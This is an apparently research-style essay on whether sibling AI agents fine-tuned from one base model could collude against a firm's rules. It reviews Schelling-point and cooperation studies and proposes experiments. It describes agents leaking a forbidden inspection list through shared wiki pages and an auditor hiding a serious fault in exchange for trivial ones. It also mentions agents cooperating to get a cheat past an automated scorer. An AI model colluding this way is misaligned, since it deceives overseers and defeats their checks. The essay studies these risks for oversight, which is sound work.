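On average, two different sizes of Qwen match 10% of the time, while Gemma matches a Qwen model 19% of the time. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B match only 2.7% of the time, less often than either matches Gemma. Other pairs of Qwen sizes match more often, and Qwen3-14B matches Qwen3-32B as often as it matches its own copies. Qwen3-32B's figures are the least certain because its copies rarely wrote anything, but even without it, Qwen models match each other no more often than they match Gemma (8% versus 10%).

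Qwen3-32B even matches Gemma more often than it matches its own copies, because Gemma usually chooses one title that Qwen3-32B also chooses often, while Qwen3-32B varies its choices more. The same could happen between two siblings if fine-tuning made one much more consistent than the other.

Collusion rates give a similar picture. In even mixes of sixteen copies, the two Qwen models fell about as far below their weighted average as either did with Gemma:

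| Eight copies of each | Collusion rate | Weighted average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 41.5% | 48.4% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B | 48.0% | 55.8% | 7.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B | 59.8% | 65.8% | 6.1 points |

This is good evidence that a shared product name doesn't guarantee shared titles, but weak evidence about siblings, because these models differ in size and so weren't fine-tuned from the same weights. An auditor and a coder fine-tuned from one base model start with identical preferences, and could keep far more in common than Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B ever had.

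The game also requires an exact title, including capital letters. Qwen3-8B often wrote "construction share" where Gemma wrote "Construction Share", and the wiki treated these as different pages. If it had ignored capitalization, the match between the two models would have risen from 5.4% to at least 8.3%. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal test of a range of models, gave each model a point for every other model whose answer was identical character for character. The models did worse than the test's author expected, and did not fully agree even on prompts as simple as "a moon". Agents that choose from a list of existing files avoid this problem.

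Aharon and colleagues report that using models from one family substantially improved coordination on their multiple-choice Amsterdam and Nottingham questions. When trying to match, three Llama models of 70 billion parameters scored 2.24 on the Amsterdam questions and 2.50 on the Nottingham ones, on a scale where random choice scores 1. Two Qwen models of 72 billion parameters scored 1.92 and 2.14, and people scored 1.85 and 2.18. Some of the Llama models may derive from the same base weights, since they are successive releases of the same size, but the study does not separate the effect of shared weights from that of shared data.

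These scores probably exaggerate the benefit. The researchers pooled all the answers from a family and compared answers drawn from the pool, so many comparisons were between two answers by the same model. That happens about a seventh of the time with seven models, a third with the three Llamas, and half with the two Qwens.

Suppose two answers from the same model agree 60% of the time, and answers from different models agree 30% of the time whether or not the models are related. The agreement rate would be 34% in the pool of seven, 40% in the Llama pool and 45% in the Qwen pool. The families would appear to coordinate better even though being related had no effect. There may still be a real family advantage, but measuring it requires excluding comparisons of a model with itself.

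A shared prompt can also change a family's score considerably. Telling the Qwen models that they and their partner came from Amsterdam raised their Amsterdam score from 1.92 to 2.80. Recommending that they choose the option least like the others lowered their Nottingham score from 2.14 to 1.69. If the firm gives all its specialists the same standing instructions, those instructions could restore a Schelling point that fine-tuning had removed, or remove one that it had left intact.

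### Parents and their fine-tuned children

The closest existing test of models related by their weights is the naming experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, which compared every pair among 16 models. Two of those pairs appear to be a model and its fine-tuned version, although the study does not trace their ancestry. One pair is Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, and the other is Llama-3.3-70B and a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size built on Llama.

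How often each model agrees with its own copies limits how often parent and child can agree with each other. If those two rates are M_PP and M_CC, the rate between parent and child cannot exceed √(M_PP × M_CC), apart from sampling error. This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products. It gives the following ceilings:

| Pair | Task | Parent with its copy | Child with its copy | Most that parent and child can agree |
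|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek's Llama | Pick | 68% | 37% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek's Llama | Match | 81% | 74% | 77% |
| Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning | Pick | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning | Match | 65% | 74% | 69% |

When the models pick an answer without trying to match, the DeepSeek model can agree with Llama at most 50% of the time, while two copies of Llama agree 68% of the time. If the DeepSeek model was fine-tuned from Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuning must have lowered this agreement by at least 18 percentage points. When both models try to match, their maximum possible agreement is only 4 points below the rate for two copies of Llama, so the loss could be small.

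It could also be large, because a ceiling doesn't show how close a pair comes to it. Two models can each be very consistent and still choose different answers. We could conclude that shared ancestry helps only if parent and child agreed more often than equally consistent models with no common ancestor.

Random sampling alone does not explain the DeepSeek model's low consistency, because the researchers ran that model at a temperature of 0.5 and Llama at 1, and a lower temperature normally makes copies agree more. A likelier cause is that the DeepSeek model reasons before answering, since telling models to think thoroughly also reduced habitual agreement elsewhere in this study. The three reasoning models that DeepSeek built on Llama and Qwen all agreed with their own copies 28% to 37% of the time when picking, so their common training may have affected their consistency more than their different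 starting weights did.

Those three models could help to separate the effect of shared weights from the effect of shared training data. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama shares its starting weights with the original Llama and its later training with DeepSeek's Qwen model. If its answers overlap with the original Llama's more than we would expect from its consistency, the starting weights still influence its answers. If they overlap more with those of DeepSeek's Qwen model, the later training has the stronger influence.

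Fine-tuning also seems to change how trying to match affects agreement. Copies of Phi-4 agreed slightly less often when they tried to match than when they simply picked an answer, while copies of Phi-4-Reasoning agreed 15 points more often when they tried. If the firm trains its auditor to reason and its purchasing agent to answer at once, the auditor might pass over the answer both would pick by habit and look for a better Schelling point.

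Results that compare a base model with its fine-tuned versions put only loose limits on how much those versions differ from each other. In the opening example, D between the base model and either specialist is 0.125 (0.25² + 0.25²), but D between the specialists is 0.5. Training moved them in opposite directions, so their probabilities are twice as far from each other as from the base model's, and the squared distance is four times as large. If training had moved both in the same direction by the same amount, D between them would be zero. An auditor and a purchasing agent could therefore each stay fairly close to their base model and still be much further from each other.

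### Why a weak overlap can be enough

A large group of models can exchange information even if any two of them rarely choose the same page title, because a reader needs only one model to have posted on the page it opens. Suppose eight auditors independently post the inspection list, using the file probabilities in the opening example, and another agent opens one file. The agent finds the list 92% of the time if it is also an auditor (a copy) and 84% of the time if it is a purchasing agent (a sibling). With only one auditor posting, those rates are 54% and 29%, so the seven additional posters reduce the sibling's disadvantage from 25 percentage points to 8.

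The same reasoning applies to Qwen3-8B and Gemma, which match only 5.4% of the time. If each of eight posters had an independent 5.4% chance of matching a reader, the reader would find at least one post 36% of the time (1 − 0.946⁸). That is an upper limit, because extra posters don't help readers that look under titles nobody uses.

The chance of success also depends on which model reads. Based on the title probabilities, Gemma has about a 34% chance when it reads and eight Qwen copies post, but Qwen has only about a 14% chance when the roles are reversed. Every title that Gemma opens is one that Qwen sometimes uses, so with enough Qwen posters Gemma would almost always succeed. Qwen has only a 15% chance of opening a title that Gemma ever uses, so adding Gemma posters cannot raise its chance of success above that. These calculations assume that every holder posts and that each model opens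 titles with the same probabilities as it writes them.

An auditor that varies its choice of file may therefore be more dangerous to the firm than a consistent one. If many auditors leave their lists in various files, one will eventually use a file that the purchasing agent opens. If they all used the same file and the purchasing agent always opened a different one, adding more auditors would not make a match more likely.

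### What else can separate two models' choices?

Copies can fail to share a convention even when they are free to talk. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model the same maze with different squares hidden and asked them to agree on a route. In one conversation between copies of Grok 3, one copy gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the other used (column, row). The start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which mean the same thing in either order, so the mismatch went unnoticed. The first copy eventually accepted that a square was a wall, although its own map showed a clear path.

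Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when working with a copy of themselves than when working alone. The drop seemed largest for small models distilled from larger ones, which suggests that training can preserve a model's skill at a task better than its ability to coordinate on it. That would matter if the firm used distillation to make a cheaper purchasing agent.

Small differences in a prompt can also move a Schelling point. In the wiki game, each copy's notes listed two states that never came up in a question. When Tan and colleagues removed one of these entries, Qwen3-8B chose its most common title 61.5% of the time, up from 46.5%. How someone runs a model can matter too. Groups of sixteen Qwen3-32B copies colluded in 3.1% of their chances on the researchers' own computer and 9.2% on an outside service that stored the weights less precisely.

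A comparison between an auditor and a purchasing agent could therefore find a difference that their fine-tuning didn't cause. The firm's real specialists would differ in their prompts and perhaps their servers as well as their fine-tuning, so their choices could diverge for several reasons at once. An experiment to isolate the effect of fine-tuning has to keep everything else the same.

### An experiment on siblings

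None of these studies fine-tuned one base model in several controlled ways and then measured how often the resulting specialists agreed. Such an experiment could start by giving an open base model brief instruction training, so that every sibling can answer questions. The researchers would then train specialists in coding, auditing and negotiation, each once on example answers and once with reinforcement learning. The experiment should compare the two methods because reinforcement learning usually changes the weights much less, which might leave more of the original preferences intact.

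They would save each specialist after, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. They would also train every specialist twice, with the training data in a different order, and repeat the whole procedure on an unrelated base model of similar size. That makes 12 training runs and 36 saved models for each base. The important comparisons would be these:

| Pair | What differs |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the auditor | Only the random choice of words |
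| Two auditors from separate training runs | The order of the training data |
| An auditor and a purchasing agent from one base | The role |
| Two auditors from unrelated bases | The base model |
| An auditor and a purchasing agent from unrelated bases | The role and the base model |

The researchers need the two auditors from separate training runs as a control, because otherwise they could mistake the ordinary drift of any long training run for an effect of the auditor's job.

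One useful measure is the share of the copies' advantage over unrelated models that siblings keep:

share kept = (siblings' agreement − unrelated agreement) / (copies' agreement − unrelated agreement)

If copies agree 54% of the time, siblings 29%, and specialists from unrelated bases 20%, the siblings have kept 9 of the 34 percentage points by which copies exceed unrelated specialists, or 26%. The copies' figure should be the average of the two specialists' rates of agreement with their own copies. The researchers should also report D, because a specialist that becomes more consistent can change the agreement rates even if its most common answer stays the same.

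The test should use questions on which copies of a model usually agree and unrelated models usually don't, such as the wiki titles. In the naming experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, Toyota made up 92% of all the models' answers when they picked a car manufacturer and 98% when they tried to match. Models fine-tuned from one base would almost certainly still agree on Toyota, but so would unrelated models, so the result would show nothing about the effect of a shared base. There should be hundreds of questions, because a tiny change in probabilities can reverse a close choice on any single one.

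Each pair should answer once without trying to match and once while trying to match, first with identical prompts and then with prompts that describe their jobs. Some questions should offer a list of files, in a different random order for each model, and others should require a typed name. The researchers could then put siblings into mixed groups in the wiki game, remove the rule against sharing, and test whether agreement in pairs predicts how much information passes between roles.

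It is hard to predict how much a specialist's role would matter. If two auditors from separate training runs drift apart as fast as an auditor and a purchasing agent do, the drift comes from training in general. The firm could then weaken a shared Schelling point by retraining one of its specialists on the same data in a new order.

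## Do kinship and differing aims change the willingness to collude?

Even if an auditor and a purchasing agent still choose the same file, they can leak the firm's inspection list only if both are willing to break the rule. Their shared base model might make them more willing, because each can expect the other to decide as it does, but their different jobs might make them less willing, because each has learned to pursue something different. Researchers have tested the first idea on copies of the same model and on unrelated models, but apparently not on models fine-tuned from one base model for different jobs.

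### Why might related agents cooperate?

Suppose the auditor has the inspection list, and the purchasing agent has supplier records that would save the auditor work. The firm forbids them to share either. Each must decide whether to post its information before seeing whether the other has. Each starts with one point. An agent that posts loses one point, to reflect the risk that the firm finds out, and the other agent gains two. The table lists the auditor's points first.

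| | Purchasing agent posts | Purchasing agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor posts | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Auditor withholds | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma: withholding earns an agent one point more whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both post.

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a probability p that the purchasing agent will make the same choice it does. If the auditor posts, it expects 2p points. If it withholds, it gets one point with probability p and three otherwise, for an expected 3 − 2p points.

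| Probability of the same choice | Expected points from posting | Expected points from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Players in the same position should expect to reach the same decision, so they should choose whatever would be best if they all chose it. The reasoning fits evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it would be evidence for.

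Causal decision theorists reply that the auditor's choice has no effect on the purchasing agent's. Posting would only give the auditor favorable evidence about what the purchasing agent will do, so the auditor would still be one point better off withholding, even against a perfect copy. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that this old dispute matters more for AI agents than for people, because two agents may use the same model to decide. Some theorists go further and treat the choices of two copies as logically linked. That is more plausible for copies with the same prompt than for siblings with different weights.

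The argument needs more than a high agreement rate. Let a be the probability that the purchasing agent posts if the auditor posts, and b the probability that it posts if the auditor withholds. On average, posting earns the auditor 2a points and withholding earns 1 + 2b, so posting is better only if a − b is more than one half. Suppose each specialist posts 5% of the time, independently of the other. They make the same choice 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), but a and b are both 5%, so the auditor's choice is no evidence about the purchasing agent's. Posting would earn the auditor 0.1 points on average, instead of 1.1 for withholding.

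*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) describes a game that avoids the dispute. Each player submits a policy, such as a program, and both policies then receive a credible number for how different they are. A policy can cooperate if the number is low and defect if it is high. Switching to a policy of always defecting would raise the number and cause the other policy to defect, so even a causal decision theorist has a reason to cooperate. The firm's specialists would need a trustworthy measure of this kind, and knowing that they share a base model doesn't give them one.

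### Four explanations for the same leak

If the auditor and the purchasing agent do exchange their information, kinship may have had little to do with it. At least four things could have led the auditor to post:

| Explanation | Why the auditor posts | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | Both agents want the result of the exchange | Giving one of them a different goal |
| Shared habit | Its prompt and weights make posting likely, whoever else is there | A different prompt or further training |
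| Expected likeness | It treats its own choice as evidence of the other's | Telling it that the other decides independently |
| Loyalty to kin | It cares more about a relative's success than a stranger's | Telling it that the other is unrelated |

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents were trying to get the same automated scorer to accept a cheat. Nearly all the agents were copies, but their cooperation is weak evidence of loyalty because they shared a goal.

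Expected likeness and loyalty are the hardest to separate, because related models often do decide alike. An experimenter has to vary the two independently, by pairing a model with a relative that decides differently and with a stranger that decides the same way. Za, Panos and Čuhel ran controlled tests of this kind in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven frontier models and over 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose decisions correlated with their own as with a correlated version of themselves, which is evidence against loyalty, at least in those games.

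### Do models cooperate with partners they think are similar?

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models the same payoffs as in the auditor's dilemma. The prompt included a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similarly the model and its partner reasoned about strategic problems. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. In one answer, it reasoned that two identical players would both see that defecting was the better move.

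Many of the models calculated that cooperation is the better choice above 50% similarity, not 75%. They treated the similarity score as the probability that the partner would copy their choice, and assumed that the partner would otherwise decide independently. The score then equals a − b, which must exceed one half for cooperation to be the better choice. If the independent choice is a coin toss, a score of 50% means that the two players match 75% of the time, so the two thresholds are equivalent.

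The models' written reasons are more consistent with expecting similar agents to choose alike than with loyalty. Another model checked each answer for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own points was common throughout, and superrational reasoning appeared in up to 96% of answers as the similarity score rose, while concern for the players' total welfare was mostly absent. Written reasons are imperfect evidence, since Ballestero and colleagues found that a model's explanation can change much more than its choice. But the models also responded to the stakes as this explanation predicts. If posting gave the other agent five points instead of two, the similarity threshold for cooperating would fall from 50% to 20%. When the researchers raised the benefit of cooperation to that level or higher, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached 10% to 30%. Models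 may therefore need less similarity to collude on a more valuable leak.

Models cooperated less in groups. In a three-player game, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42% of the time, even at 100% similarity. The researchers suggest that a score of 50% for each partner leaves only a 25% chance that both will follow. But each partner that follows adds the same amount to the payoff in this game, so the threshold for cooperating is still 50%, and the models cooperated less than their own kind of calculation justifies.

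Models were also bad at judging whether a score was meaningful. When the prompt said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised it as noise, and even their cooperation rates sometimes reached 100%. In another test, five models read one another's answers and reasoning and estimated how similar they were. Their estimates were high even on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge on which their answers often differed.

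The researchers then had the models play using these scores. The average payoff is 1 if everyone defects and 2 if everyone cooperates. It was 1.02 when the scores came from the models' actual agreement on that exam, and 1.62 when they came from the models' own estimates. An auditor might likewise overestimate how much the purchasing agent resembles it, and break a rule because it expects a correlation that fine-tuning has removed.

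### Games against a named copy

Telling a model its partner's name is a simpler test, but the results are much less consistent. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a 20-round public-goods game. Each player received ten points per round and could put any number of them into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it evenly, so with two players, each contributed point gave 0.8 points to the contributor and 0.8 to the other player.

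The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with a large Qwen3 model. They told each model either that its partner was "another AI agent" or that its partner had the same name as the model itself. The second statement was false in these pairs, so the experiment tested the effect of believing in kinship between unrelated models. The researchers also told the models to serve the common good, told them to maximise their own points, or gave them neither instruction. A second study reworded the prompts and stopped asking for reasons and repeating the partner's name every round. The table shows how much being told that the partner had the same name changed a model's average contribution when both players had the same instruction.

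| Model | Common good, first study | Own points, first study | Common good, second study | Own points, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, the name made selfish players more generous and public-spirited players less so, whereas loyalty should have raised contributions under both instructions. When the two players had different aims, every model except Llama mostly kept to this pattern. With GPT-4o serving the common good and Sonnet 4 maximising its own points, the name lowered GPT-4o's contributions by 2.0 points and raised Sonnet's by 3.9. The name had the opposite effect on Llama, raising its contributions by 2.6 points when it served the common good and Qwen was selfish, and lowering them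 by 1.8 when the aims were reversed. Qwen's contributions moved in the same direction as Llama's both times, so Llama may have been following its partner. The aim affected how at least the other three models responded to apparent kinship.

Most of this effect disappeared in the second study, where no average moved by more than 1.3 points. The repeated reminders may have caused some of the effect, since Sonnet sometimes treated them as a sign that something was wrong and in one game referred to "the SEVENTH reminder".

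Only the third study used real copies, in groups of four. Sonnet 4 copies serving the common good contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more in a round when told their partners' name, the reverse of the earlier result. Qwen3 copies maximising their own points also gave up to 2.5 points more, while Llama copies with that aim gave less in later rounds. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Seven of the 12 comparisons were significant. The name clearly affects some models, but one could not have predicted from kinship alone whether they would give more or less.

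Models can also cooperate better with similar partners when nobody tells them who the partner is. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly 23 open models represent the same texts internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then had all 276 pairs play together, including each model with itself. In a five-round public-goods game, their statistical model predicted final earnings 30% to 35% higher at a similarity of 1 than at 0.

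Similarity remained the strongest of five predictors after the researchers controlled for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size. Being identical or from the same family also made a significant difference. The least similar pair was Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, which are from the same product series, so a shared family name doesn't reliably indicate similarity here either.

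The prompt didn't identify the partner, so a kinship label can't explain the result. Shared habits are a likelier cause. They would have to involve more than contributing the same amount, because similarity still mattered after the researchers controlled for the gap between the players' choices. The players saw each other's reasoning after every round, and similar models may have found it easier to follow. They could also have recognised a familiar style, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out loyalty.

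### Two tests of kinship in the wiki game

In the games so far, cooperating breaks no rule. Tan and colleagues tested kinship in their wiki quiz, where passing on an answer does. One version of the prompt said that other instances of "the same agent" were taking the quiz. Another said that they were copies of the reader, with the same weights and the same instructions. Both versions mention kinship, so the comparison shows only the effect of making it more explicit. These were the results for Gemma 3 27B, with the rule against sharing in force:

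| Copies | Collusion rate with "same agent" | Change with "same weights" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.2% | +5.0 points | −2.7 to 12.7 |
| 4 | 61.3% | +18.0 points | 11.5 to 24.2 |
| 8 | 69.3% | +11.2 points | 5.9 to 16.3 |
| 16 | 76.2% | +4.7 points | −0.9 to 10.2 |
| 32 | 91.0% | +0.1 points | −3.2 to 3.3 |
| 64 | 94.3% | −1.8 points | −3.8 to −0.1 |

The stronger wording made the copies more willing to share. In groups of four, the proportion of copies that posted an answer they first held in the second round rose from 15% to 45%. The wording did not affect their choice of meeting place, as 91% to 95% of first-round notes went to a single title under both wordings.

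Large groups had little room for a further rise, but that isn't the main reason the effect faded. When the prompt told groups of four that there were 64 copies, the stronger wording raised posting on the usual page by only 4.8 points, compared with 21.0 points when the prompt gave the true number. Simple superrationality doesn't predict this, because a copy that believed its choice determined what every other copy would do would have as much reason to post among 64 as among four. A copy that expected another copy to post anyway would have less reason to post in the larger group.

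The wording could have worked either through loyalty or by leading agents to expect the same decision from each other. It mentioned both identical weights and identical instructions, and each is a reason to expect the same decision. It also raised the rate by 17 points in groups of 16 without the rule, so it seems to encourage sharing in general rather than rule-breaking in particular. The researchers didn't test a sentence such as "the other agent comes from the same base model but has a different job", which would give a specialist much less reason to expect the same decision.

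In their second test, the only clue to kinship was how a page was written. Gemma, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120B each rewrote a page of quiz answers note by note, keeping the facts and roughly the length. Before a game between two copies, the researchers put one of these pages on the wiki under the title that the copies usually opened. They then measured how often a copy that had read the page posted its own answer.

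| Reader | No notes | Gemma's wording | Qwen's wording | gpt-oss's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.7% | 47.6% | 34.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.3% | 43.4% | 58.0% | 43.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.8% | 63.3% | 43.8% | 47.0% |

Both Gemma's and gpt-oss's posting rose most after Gemma's notes, so some of this must be due to Gemma's way of writing. To remove that influence, the researchers calculated an index for each reader by taking the size of the change produced by its own model's notes and subtracting the average change produced by the other two models' notes. Qwen posted less after reading any of the pages, so for Qwen a larger fall counts as a stronger response.

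Gemma's own notes changed its responses by 26.9 points and the other two models' notes by an average of 17.2, a difference of +9.7. The differences for Qwen and gpt-oss were about −14.5 and −6.6. The three differences average −3.8 points (95% interval −7.3 to −0.5), so on average readers responded slightly less to their own model's notes than to the others'. Each model counts once as the reader's own writer and twice as another reader's alternative, so a writer that influences every reader equally doesn't affect this average.

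The index measures influence, which isn't quite the same as willingness to help. Qwen posted more often after its own model's notes than after the others', but the index counts this against kinship because Qwen's posting had fallen less from its rate without notes. On average, posting rates were 5.9 points higher after notes from the reader's own model than after notes from other models, mostly because of Qwen. This hardly suggests loyalty, since Qwen posted most when it found no notes.

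The readers were also bad at telling who had written the notes. Gemma classified 37% of the notes in its own wording and 19% of the others as its own, while Qwen classified nearly all the notes as its own. A preference for related models can have little effect in unlabelled text if the reader doesn't recognise their writing.

### When the two agents want different things

The coder and the auditor have a more basic reason not to collude, which is that their aims conflict. Suppose training rewarded the coder for shipping programs and the auditor for finding faults. If the auditor reports a serious fault, it succeeds and the coder fails. The superrational argument is also much weaker here because the two agents face different decisions. The coder decides whether to hide a fault and the auditor decides whether to report one, so neither can learn much about the other's choice from its own.

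The coder and the auditor could still make a deal. The coder might leave some trivial faults for the auditor to report, and the auditor might overlook the serious one in return. Each would do well by its own measure, and the firm would ship a broken program. But they would have to agree, without talking, on how many trivial faults are enough. The coder would want few, because each one delays the release, and the auditor would want many.

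Suppose a deal with two faults is worth 11 points to the coder and 10 to the auditor, a deal with three faults is worth 10 to the coder and 11 to the auditor, and failing to agree is worth nothing. Either deal is far better for both agents than none. But they fail to agree if each insists on the deal it prefers, or if each accepts only the deal the other prefers. If both choose at random, they agree half the time and average 5.25 points each.

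Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that very small differences in payoffs can ruin coordination between people. In one game, they asked people to imagine that they and a University of Chicago student were each choosing a Chicago skyscraper to go to. When the payoffs in such games were equal, people often coordinated on the option with the more prominent label. When the payoffs differed even slightly, the labels had much less influence and people often failed to coordinate.

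The pattern of failures suggested that people reason only a limited number of steps about each other. Someone who expects the other to insist will give way, and someone who expects the other to give way will insist. Sibling models could do worse than unrelated ones, because they might reason to the same depth. The coder and the auditor would then both insist or both give way, and fail to coordinate every time. They would need a rule that doesn't depend on whose interest it serves, such as "take the smaller number".

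Schelling expected people to coordinate on a prominent option even when their interests conflict. According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, he thought that two opposing armies might stop at an obvious place even if one of them ended up with less territory, because each would expect the other to stop there. There is no conflict if one option is better for both sides, and *Focal Points and Payoff Information* describes good evidence that people coordinate successfully in that case.

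The comparison with people may not hold because the participants knew both players' payoffs when they chose. The coder receives no points for shipping while it works. Its rewards changed its weights during training, and a difference of one point in ten may have left no noticeable preference between the two deals. In that case, the models could still coordinate on the obvious option. Training could equally have made the auditor so reluctant to overlook any serious fault that it wouldn't do so in exchange for any number of trivial ones, leaving no deal to coordinate on.

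Small payoff differences may also affect models less when the models already have a strong habit, as may have happened with GPT-oss-120B in the disc game of Aharon and colleagues. The firm could test its own specialists by asking them to choose between two harmless deals worth equal points, then changing the points so that each side does slightly better under a different deal. If the specialists then agree less often, they are responding to the payoffs much as people do. If they agree just as often, the firm shouldn't rely on opposed rewards alone to keep them from finding a deal.
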